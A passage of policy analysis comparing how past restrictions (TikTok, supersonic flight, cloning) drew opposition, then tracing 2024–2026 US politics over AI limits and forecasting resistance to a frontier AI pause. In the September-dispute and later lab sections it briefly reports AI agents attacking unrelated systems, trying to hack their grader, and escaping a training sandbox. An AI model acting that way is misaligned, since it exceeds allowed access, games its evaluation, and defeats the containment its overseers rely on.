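President Joe Biden signed the law in April 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. TikTok went offline for less than a day. Trump, who had tried to ban it during his first term but had since changed his mind, then told officials not to enforce the law. He extended the delay several times, the last time until January 23, 2026, according to Chain Store Age.

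A day before that deadline, ByteDance completed a deal to transfer TikTok's American business to a joint venture. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reported that the software company Oracle and two investment firms together own 45 percent of the venture. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent at which the law treats a company as under foreign control. The joint venture said TikTok had 200 million American users, according to SiliconANGLE's *TikTok US is finally a done deal* (2026).

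Both sides won a partial victory. Congress got a change of ownership a year late, and users kept TikTok. Their calls had failed to stop the bill, but there were so many users that the president was probably reluctant to take the app away. Congress had no easy way to make him enforce the law.

### The supersonic ban

Aircraft flying faster than sound create shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying supersonically over the United States without special permission. The agency acted after opinion surveys showed concern about noise, according to *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026).

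The ban on supersonic flight over land took no existing service away from passengers, because no airline yet flew them faster than sound. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, so no American manufacturer had one to sell. Concorde's British and French backers fought for the right to land in New York and won it in 1977, but they didn't need to overturn the ban, because Concorde could slow down before it reached the coast.

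The 1973 rule also left room for change. The FAA said it wanted to protect people from sonic booms and had no objection to speed itself, according to its *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). At the time, researchers couldn't identify an acceptable level of boom. The agency reconsidered its noise rules for supersonic aircraft in 1986 and 1990, but in 1994 it withdrew a proposal to set new limits because it wanted more research.

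Opposition to the ban on supersonic flight grew stronger when new companies had aircraft to promote. Boom Supersonic was founded in 2014, and in 2018 Congress told the FAA to take the lead on rules for supersonic flight. Boom flew a test plane faster than sound in January 2025, and that June Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days. The agency missed the deadline and published a proposal in July 2026.

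Under the FAA's proposal, an aircraft could exceed the speed of sound if the pressure from its boom at ground level stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. At the right altitude and speed, the atmosphere can bend the shock waves upward before they reach the ground, so people below hear no boom. The FAA would replace a speed limit with a noise limit and keep much of the protection that people wanted in 1973.

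In March 2026, the House passed by voice vote a bill to require a similar change, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The voice vote suggests that the ban had few determined defenders left. Most Americans have never lived under regular sonic booms, so they may not know what the rule protects them from. The ban was still in force when the public comment period ended in August 2026.

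### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997, Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, creating Dolly, and governments quickly began considering how to stop anyone from cloning a child. California adopted a five-year moratorium that year and made it permanent in 2002. Many countries passed their own bans.

Hardly anyone organized against the limits on human cloning. Cloning had produced many failed pregnancies and unhealthy animals, so few doctors wanted to try it on people. Infertile couples, who might have wanted cloning most, already had safer treatments, and no company was earning money from cloning.

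Limits on reproductive cloning became controversial only when legislators tried to extend them to research. Scientists wanted to clone human embryos to make stem cells that matched a patient, not to produce a child. Bills in Congress would have punished any type of human cloning with 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. Supporters of stem-cell research blocked the bills in the Senate. As a result, the United States still has no federal law specifically banning reproductive cloning, although almost nobody in Congress defended the practice.

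Proposition 71 set aside money for cloning embryos for research but prohibited funding for reproductive cloning, as Oransky noted in *California OKs stem cell measure*. Researchers wanted the restriction to stop there. Scientists could accept this narrow ban and even recommend it, but some of its supporters would have lost out under a broader one and fought it.

### Taking away and preventing

The table compares the six restrictions. "In use" refers to the product or service that people stood to lose.

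| Restriction | Already in use? | Who lost | How concentrated were the losses? | Who defended the rule? | How long did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal limits on stem-cell funding, 2001 | Research yes, treatments no | Researchers and patients hoping for treatments | High for laboratories and some families | Bush and religious conservatives | Seven and a half years, but California voted to fund the excluded research after three |
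| AB 5 for app-based drivers, 2019 | Yes | Uber, Lyft, delivery companies and some drivers | Very high for the companies | Unions and Democratic legislators | Just over a year after signing |
| SEC crypto enforcement, from late 2022 | Yes | Exchanges and companies that issued tokens | Very high for the companies | SEC leaders and many Democrats | Under two years for the Coinbase case |
| TikTok law, 2024 | Yes | ByteDance, users and businesses that advertised on the app | Very high for ByteDance, modest for most users | Large majorities of both parties in Congress | Unenforced for a year, then ByteDance sold most of the business |
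| Supersonic flight ban, 1973 | No | Aircraft makers and future passengers | Low until new companies appeared | The FAA and people who disliked the noise | 53 years, and still in force in August 2026 |
| Limits on reproductive cloning, from 1997 | No | A few would-be parents and doctors | Very low | Almost everyone, including stem-cell researchers | Still in force in California after 29 years |

The cases seem at first to support the idea that people fight harder to keep something than to obtain it. Within about two years, opponents had largely escaped or delayed all three restrictions on products already in use, whereas the two bans on products that nobody yet used lasted for decades. Loss aversion would predict this, because a ban feels like a loss mainly to people who already use the product.

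Stem-cell research fits this pattern less well. No patient had an embryonic stem-cell treatment to lose, yet patients and their families helped their side outspend the other by more than 60 to 1. For a parent whose child has diabetes, a delayed cure can feel like a loss because the illness is already doing harm, whereas supersonic travel promised most people only a shorter flight. People may therefore judge a restriction against the future they expect as well as against what they have now.

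Money and organization could explain the pattern even without loss aversion. A product in use usually has a company behind it, with revenue, lawyers and a way to contact its customers. Uber and Lyft could afford their campaign because they were already operating. A ban adopted before an industry exists keeps it from earning the money to pay lobbyists.

Users seem to have had less influence than one would expect from their numbers. TikTok's users flooded Congress with calls, but the company still lost by 287 votes in the House. Crypto owners were peripheral to Fairshake's campaign, which ran advertisements about groceries rather than crypto. Users probably had the most influence in California, where they could vote directly on Proposition 22 and the companies could tell them how to vote.

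Companies also don't always fight when their product is banned. Most brewers and distillers gave up after National Prohibition closed their industry. A restriction that cuts off a company's income may leave it too weak to resist, while a company that can keep operating during a lawsuit or until a distant deadline has time and money to organize. Uber, Coinbase and ByteDance all kept operating while they fought.

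### What six cases can prove

These six cases can suggest explanations but can't show how often each one is right. If we count the stem-cell limits as lasting, because they remained in force for seven and a half years, then the three restrictions on products already in use gave way quickly and the other three lasted. If prior use made no difference, this split would occur by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three cases out of six.

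That seems like fairly strong evidence, but changing one debatable judgment would weaken it. If we count Proposition 71 as defeating the stem-cell limits, because it replaced the missing money, four restrictions gave way and two held. The chance that all three products in use would fall among those that gave way then rises from one in 20 to one in five. Counting the TikTok law as a success, because ByteDance did sell, also raises the figure to one in five.

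Even these odds assume a random sample of cases, but this section includes the supersonic ban and the limits on cloning because they lasted, and the other four because people fought them. The three fights over products in use also happened after 2018, when companies could reach millions of customers through their phones and spend unlimited sums on elections. The supersonic ban dates from 1973 and the cloning limits from the years after 1997, so the difference in resistance may partly reflect changes in American politics.

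A better test would start with every technology restriction that a set of governments adopted in a given period, and record who used each product before checking what happened. The list would include many products that disappeared with little protest. In 1978, for example, American regulators banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. Millions of people had these sprays at home, but they could switch to products such as deodorant sold in another kind of can.

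## Who has mobilized over AI limits so far

AI companies and their investors organized before they had lost a product. In 2024, when the United States had no national limits on training AI models, they fought a California bill. By the end of 2026, both supporters and opponents of AI limits had spent millions of dollars on elections. By then, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and some of the companies with the most to lose from a pause were asking for limits.

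### California and the power to regulate

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. California's attorney general could have sued them over a catastrophe. A company that met these requirements could still have trained a model as powerful as it liked, so the bill would not have paused AI development.

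Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. So did Y Combinator, which funds startups, and many startup founders, although few of them could have afforded to train a model that the bill covered. A few small safety groups sponsored it, with support from prominent AI researchers and Elon Musk. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, whether or not people used them for anything dangerous.

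The safety groups had lost, but Wiener came back with a narrower bill, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. By then New York's legislature had passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores co-wrote.

Opponents of state regulation had meanwhile turned to Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republican governors and state attorneys general objected, and on July 1 the Senate removed the provision by 99 to 1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also campaigned against it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his complaint that the plan would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal law. A second attempt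 stalled that December, and President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The two super PAC networks

The first big AI super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, the month after the Senate vote. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the PAC started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted light regulation and one national rulebook that would override state laws. Like crypto's Fairshake, it planned to reward allies and punish critics.

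A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later to counter it. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not go to elections, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The contest was therefore partly between AI companies, so a total for "industry money" would combine contributions to both sides.

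The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. Sledge found that $21.3 million of this, or 42 percent, went to one race, the Democratic primary for the New York House seat Bores was seeking. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent just over $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. These figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's total, but on either count more than 60 percent of the money supported Bores.

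Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and who later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had kept one critic out of Congress without gaining an ally. It may still have frightened other politicians, which was one of its aims. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," though he had reason to look for something positive in his defeat.

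Leading the Future then reported no new donations from July through September. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected, and one of Conway's aides said Conway regretted giving at all. Some of the group's later choices are hard to explain, such as spending $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

By mid-October, a safety group on the other side called Guardrails Alliance had announced $1.65 million in donations, and another, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4 million in spending. Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener, who was now running for Congress.

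Hashim and Irwin describe Leading the Future as "in dire straits". Their newsletter is not neutral, because its reporting helped provoke the revolt at OpenAI. A quarter without donations is also a weaker sign of trouble for a fund with a few very rich donors than for a membership group, and Leading the Future still had more than $20 million. But depending on so few donors also makes the fund fragile. Brockman's $25 million was nearly as much as the $28.4 million the network had spent by then.

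### What the November results can show

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and Democrats won control of Congress.

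Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates the results, because most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, including Public First's own. A bad year for Republicans explains the losses better than what the candidates said about AI.

White counted nine losses for crypto and AI super PACs in the first twelve competitive races called where they had spent money. This is little evidence about AI, because crypto groups supplied about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million and had the most expensive loss, in Ohio.

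The AI groups' behavior before the vote is better evidence. In late October Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. If donors had still expected their money to defeat AI's critics, they would probably have spent it where seats could change hands. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, the consumer group that also criticized Fairshake, thought the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and feared for their jobs.

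### Startups and employees organize in July

Two other groups organized in July 2026 without a super PAC. On July 22, nearly 200 American startups, including Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, asked the Trump administration not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They wrote through a new body called the Little Tech Association. They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of young companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*), and asked for targeted safeguards instead.

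In 2024 startups and most of the large AI companies had both opposed SB 1047. Now the startups were defending cheap Chinese models that they already used, while the big American labs stood to gain from a ban. The administration had not yet banned anything, so this was also anticipatory countermobilization. The Record reported in November that the Republican chairs of two House committees wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which is much narrower than the ban the startups feared. It is unclear how much the startups' letter contributed to the narrower scope.

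A few days after several large labs publicly championed open models, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. As Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories wanted the option to exist in case the technology outpaced its developers.

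The letter carried weight because of its signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it officially. Signing was easy because it committed nobody to anything. But AI companies compete hard for researchers, which gives their staff unusual influence over them, as Brockman found when he had to withdraw his donation two months later.

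### The September dispute

On September 8, OpenAI described its progress toward AI that can improve itself, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Four days later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

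The essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check whether the company kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

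Altman and Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI models, responded favorably. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab, also backed a slowdown. Altman said giving safety more attention would have a downside but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

The strongest opposition came from the White House and its allies. Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said, "Whoever wins AI wins." Jensen Huang also opposed slowing down. His company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips used to train advanced models, so a limit on training could cost it a great deal. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the labs to slow themselves down if they were worried. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed with Sacks and rejected an emergency moratorium, but wanted a safety summit. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu,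 2026) reports that accelerationists suspected the leading companies of wanting rules that would protect their position.

Companies can have an honest reason to want a rule that they wouldn't follow alone. Suppose two labs would each earn $4 billion if both raced and $6 billion if both slowed down, because slower work would avoid expensive accidents. If only one slowed down, it would earn $1 billion and its rival would earn $8 billion. Each lab would earn more by racing, whatever the other did, but both would gain from a law that slowed them equally.

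This doesn't refute the accelerationists' suspicion, because a law that slows everyone equally also keeps the leading company in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shared some of that concern from the opposite political side. He agreed that an unregulated race was dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. He didn't think the industry should police itself.

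The dispute did not follow party lines exactly. In Michigan's Senate race, both major-party candidates favored slowing or restricting AI. The Republican nominee, Mike Rogers, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development." His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, later called for a ban on superintelligent AI.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23 went much further than Amodei's proposal. Besides banning superintelligence, it would pause the development of advanced AI until Congress had created a Department of Artificial Intelligence and the department had issued safety rules. Developers would have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The temporary pause is closer to a frontier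 AI pause than the permanent ban is, because it would take effect without anyone having to decide what counts as superintelligence.

The ban would also cover models with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people, modifying themselves or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

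Safety campaigners were divided over the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the two lawmakers deserved credit, but he wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse it. This disagreement was public before the movement had won anything at the national level, whereas movements often divide over what to ask for after they win.

In Congress, most of the argument was about whether federal rules should override state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would override some of them, and many Democrats refused to support it for that reason. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed constant oversight of frontier models and did not mention overriding state laws. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, replied that there would be no compromise without an override. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported these positions in *Democrats prepare to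 battle over AI regulation* and expected none of the bills to pass in 2026.

In 2025, opponents of state AI regulation asked Congress to block state laws and offered nothing in return. By October 2026, they had softened their position and were discussing which federal rules to accept in exchange. The White House had also shifted slightly. It set up a task force on AI risk in October and published an accord that encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators.

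### What the labs have done since

Anthropic and OpenAI have each taken voluntary steps, but neither has accepted an enforced halt. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. On November 30, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. He called six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American labs (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

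Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help improve future ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the gap partly to pressure from investors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's original proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a better figure than 50.

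OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because an AI agent had escaped from its isolated training environment. On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed that all labs accept shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Agreeing on details will be difficult. Altman has presented OpenAI's employees with three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

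Brockman helped fund a super PAC against AI regulation in 2025, but by the end of 2026 he was calling for limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind, or he may have always wanted one lenient rule for everyone. Either way, researchers can't sort AI companies into winners and losers just by asking which ones would lose money from a limit.

Amodei is the most prominent advocate of slower AI progress, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

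### Two cases of lost access

People have lost access to AI models twice in ways that might have provoked organized resistance. The first time was on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had a warm manner, and some users regarded it as a friend or even a partner. They complained widely on social media, often under the slogan "keep4o", and within about a day OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised to restore the model for paying customers.

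OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Users protested and signed petitions, but this time the company went ahead, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. That could still have been hundreds of thousands of people. They felt strongly, but unlike Uber's customers and TikTok's users, they had no company to pay for a campaign or tell them whom to call. Their only target was also OpenAI, which could grant their demand in a day, so they had little reason to build a lasting organization.

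The second loss came from the government. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. The government also persuaded OpenAI to limit the initial release of its next model. A Lawfare analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice, although Trump had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

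This was the closest the United States had come to an enforced limit on frontier AI, and it came from an administration that opposed regulation. There is little evidence of how Anthropic's customers reacted, and little sign of a public campaign on their behalf. Businesses may have complained privately, and most users could switch to an older Anthropic model or a competitor's. The withdrawal did not bring accelerationists a lasting surge of money either, since Leading the Future received no donations in the quarter that began on the day the models came back.

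The two cases suggest that a short loss with good substitutes doesn't create a movement. They are weaker evidence about longer losses, because nobody had time to raise money in 19 days and Anthropic had reason to settle quietly with a government that could withdraw the company's models again.

### Public support

The accelerationists are a small minority in polls. In October 2026, AP-NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent of American adults held the view in its title, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

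People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to stop it, and neither poll shows how many people would vote, donate or march over the issue. The data center votes are stronger evidence of commitment because they had consequences. But a resident may vote against a data center because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills and still use chatbots. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centers with helping Democrats in key races, which is a narrower claim than that voters wanted a limit on frontier models.

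Organization is the hardest of the three to measure. Super PACs have no members, and the two July letters record only one-time signatures from companies and employees. Accelerationists have had rich donors and the president's sympathy but few ordinary supporters. Safety groups have had broad public agreement and a growing amount of money, much of it from people who work at AI companies.

### Which side was losing?

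The answer changed several times in two years.

| Date | Event | Who lost | What the losers did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoed SB 1047 | Safety groups | Won a narrower California law a year later |
| July 2025 | The Senate refused to block state AI laws | Opponents of state regulation | Investors launched Leading the Future, and allies in Washington tried again in December |
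| June 2026 | Bores lost his primary | Public First and its donors | Public First kept spending, and newer safety groups joined it |
| June 2026 | The government forced two Anthropic models off the market | Anthropic and its customers | Little in public, and the models soon returned |
| September 2026 | Trump and Johnson rejected mandatory limits | Lab leaders and lawmakers who wanted them | Labs adopted small voluntary limits, and Democrats drafted more bills |
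| November 2026 | Democrats won Congress, and voters rejected 40 data center measures | Leading the Future and data center developers | Too early to know |

Industry groups launched Leading the Future before any national limit on AI existed, but they had already suffered a defeat. The Senate had just refused to protect them from state laws, and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act. This timing fits Meyer and Staggenborg's view that opponents organize when a movement shows signs of success. The Senate vote may not have caused the launch, however, because donors need time to assemble $100 million and Fairshake's victories in 2024 had already given them a model to copy.

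Safety groups grew after the veto of SB 1047 and again after Bores lost. These defeats may have contributed to the growth, but AI was also becoming much more capable, and the incidents of summer 2026 would have alarmed donors even if Bores had won. Public First is the clearest case of one side organizing in response to the other, since it was founded to counter Leading the Future.

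## Would a frontier AI pause provoke the same response?

A frontier AI pause would probably provoke organized opposition faster than *Roe* did, because its opponents already have super PACs, lobbyists and allies in government. The opposition would involve fewer people, since most of the public would not notice the absence of a more capable model. Opponents would therefore be more likely to weaken the pause through exemptions and lax enforcement than to build a mass movement for repeal. No government has tried such a pause, so these forecasts are inferences from what each group would lose and how it has behaved so far.

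### What each group would lose

The table assumes an American law that stops companies from training more capable models but leaves existing models available. The ratings are judgments.

| Group | Main loss | How visible? | Existing organization | Likely staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers and data-center builders | Future orders | High | Strong | High for chipmakers, lower for builders in debt |
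| Frontier labs | Future products, perhaps their lead | High inside the company | Strong but divided | High, though not all on one side |
| Investors | Expected profits | High, through share prices | Strong, but dependent on a few donors | Medium, because many can sell |
| Startups and open-weight developers | Better models to build on, or the freedom to train their own | Mixed | New and small | Low for each company |
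| Committed accelerationists | A principle | High | Few members, some rich allies | High |
| Ordinary users | Improvements they have never tried | Low | Almost none | Low |
| Patients hoping for cures | Earlier treatments | Low at first | Strong | High once involved |
| People focused on rivalry with China | Part of the American lead | Low until China catches up | Strong in Congress and the security agencies | Very high |

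Chipmakers and data center builders would lose most if a pause also limited construction. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new data centers. In *Press Play To Continue*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects that such a moratorium would crash the AI market. A limit on training alone would hurt them less, because companies could use the same chips to run existing models for customers. Nvidia could keep selling chips and pay for a long campaign against the pause, but builders that had borrowed heavily might go bankrupt before they could organize, as some brewers did under Prohibition.

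A pause could hurt or help the frontier labs. The essay *We Should Slow Down* (2026) argues that competition and the need to justify their valuations push the two leading companies to keep going. But developing new models is expensive. A lab that earned $20 billion a year, spent $12 billion serving its customers and spent $15 billion developing its next models would lose $7 billion a year. If a pause cut development spending to $5 billion and the customers stayed, it would make a profit of $3 billion. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspect that financial relief may be the real reason for the labs' interest in a slowdown. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the labs may be sincere but thinks slowing down would also help them strategically.

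Some of the labs' employees would support a pause. The Pacing the Frontier letter gained more than 1,300 signatures (Fist and Khan, *Should We Pace AI Self-Improvement*). A few employees went further and endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Fortune, *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'*, 2026).

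Investors would feel a pause at once because share prices include expected future profits. Karpf notes that Anthropic has talked of a potential market of $30 trillion, and shareholders would lose money if a pause put much of that market out of reach. A mild limit may not worry them. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading when it announced its 14-day wait, according to Reuters figures in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, though other news could have moved the price, and a real pause would last much longer. Venture capital firms have more reason to fight a pause than public shareholders do, because they can't easily sell their stakes in private companies and invest elsewhere.

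Most startups build products on other companies' models and could keep doing so during a pause. Developers who want to train open-weight models at the frontier would lose more, and they could appeal to people who dislike a few companies controlling AI.

Committed accelerationists may stay active longest, because they object on principle and cannot sell their stake. They might still disagree with one another about a particular limit. *The Pacing of the Frontier* observes that people who oppose the letter want AI to go fast, but the progress they imagine is fast mainly by historical standards. A limit that allowed that much progress would still permit most of what they expect.

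Patients have a much larger stake than users who want a better chatbot. In September, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a pause delayed a cure by one year for a disease that kills 100,000 people annually, up to 100,000 more people could die. But nobody could name those people in advance, and researchers could keep using existing models to look for treatments. Disease groups would therefore probably ask for a medical exemption first. They would be much more dangerous opponents if a drug company could point to a treatment that the pause had stopped.

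Rivalry with China would probably give opponents their most durable argument. The editorial *Hey Dario* (2026), in the Washington Free Beacon, says that pacing AI in cooperation with China would give up the American edge. Each strong Chinese model would strengthen this argument, just as new state restrictions kept abortion rights supporters aware that *Roe* was in danger. China's cooperation is doubtful, since TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) reports that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht argues that the American lead is large enough for politicians to limit AI without waiting for China. That lead may help a pause pass, but it would shrink during the pause.

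### Reasons to expect a stronger response than after *Roe*

Opponents of an AI pause could start with tens of millions of dollars and several companies that employ full-time lobbyists, whereas opponents of *Roe* had to build a national organization and then spend years winning over a party. Opponents of a pause would also face more concentrated losses than antiabortion activists, who had no financial stake in the law.

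These premises are true, but the industry got less than it expected for its money in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future had no national pause to fight at the time, though, and a company might give much more to repeal an existing law than to prevent a hypothetical one.

A pause could also become harder to defend as it ages, because better chips would raise the reward for breaking or ending it. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would continue to double every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years.

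Suppose a company could earn $5 billion from a new model, and training that model would cost $4 billion when the pause begins. At that point, ending the pause is worth $1 billion to the company. Suppose also that keeping the pause is always worth $3 billion to its defenders. In the contest model, each side spends according to its stake, and the company's chance of winning is its stake divided by the sum of both stakes.

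| Years into the pause | Cost of training the model | Company's profit if the pause ends | Company's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4 billion | $1 billion | 25% |
| 2.5 | $2 billion | $3 billion | 50% |
| 5 | $1 billion | $4 billion | 57% |
| 10 | $250 million | $4.75 billion | 61% |

Unlike most laws, the pause in this example becomes less safe with age. Most of the change comes in the first five years, because after that training is already so cheap that further savings hardly matter.

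The result depends on revenue staying at $5 billion. If many companies could afford to train the model, competition would reduce what each could earn, although more companies would want the pause to end. A pause that also limited chips or data centers would slow the fall in training costs. If cheaper training made a sudden end to the pause more dangerous, the pause's defenders would have more at stake too. The reward for resuming would probably still grow, but less steeply than in the table.

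A successful pause would also leave no disaster to show that it had been needed. *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) mocks earlier warnings by pointing out that humans still exist three years after the first famous call for a pause and that unemployment is only 4.3 percent. Opponents could use the same argument every year that a pause prevented a disaster.

### Reasons to expect a weaker response

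Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so a campaign to speed it up would start with little public support. But polls taken before a pause can't show what people would want after one. Wlezien's thermostatic model implies that many people would stop asking for more limits, even if they still opposed repeal. The industry could also campaign on other subjects, as the crypto companies did in Ohio. Public opposition would be more likely to stop a ballot measure than a quiet amendment to a spending bill.

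The labs' divisions are a better reason to expect a weak response, because a legislator could cite one AI company against another. But the labs have agreed mainly on limits that barely constrain them. On LessWrong, rahulxyz (2026) points out in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that the labs kept releasing more capable models after endorsing the idea of pacing. Amodei supports speed limits but opposes a pause, so the divisions could shrink if Congress passed a pause.

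Most users should stay quiet, because people react more strongly to losses than to missed gains (loss aversion), and a pause would take away nothing they already have. That applies less to shareholders, who already own a claim on future profits, or to patients who are getting sicker.

Accelerationists have no equivalent of the Catholic parishes that sustained the antiabortion movement, and they would struggle to knock on 200,000 doors. But a company can pay the same lobbyists every year whether or not anyone is angry, and the wealthy men who ran the main Prohibition repeal group managed without churches. Accelerationists' lack of a mass base makes a popular revolt against a pause unlikely, but it does less to prevent lawsuits, exemptions and pressure on officials.

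The reasons to expect a weaker response apply more to the public, and the reasons to expect a stronger one apply more to companies and security officials. The balance depends heavily on how Congress designs the pause.

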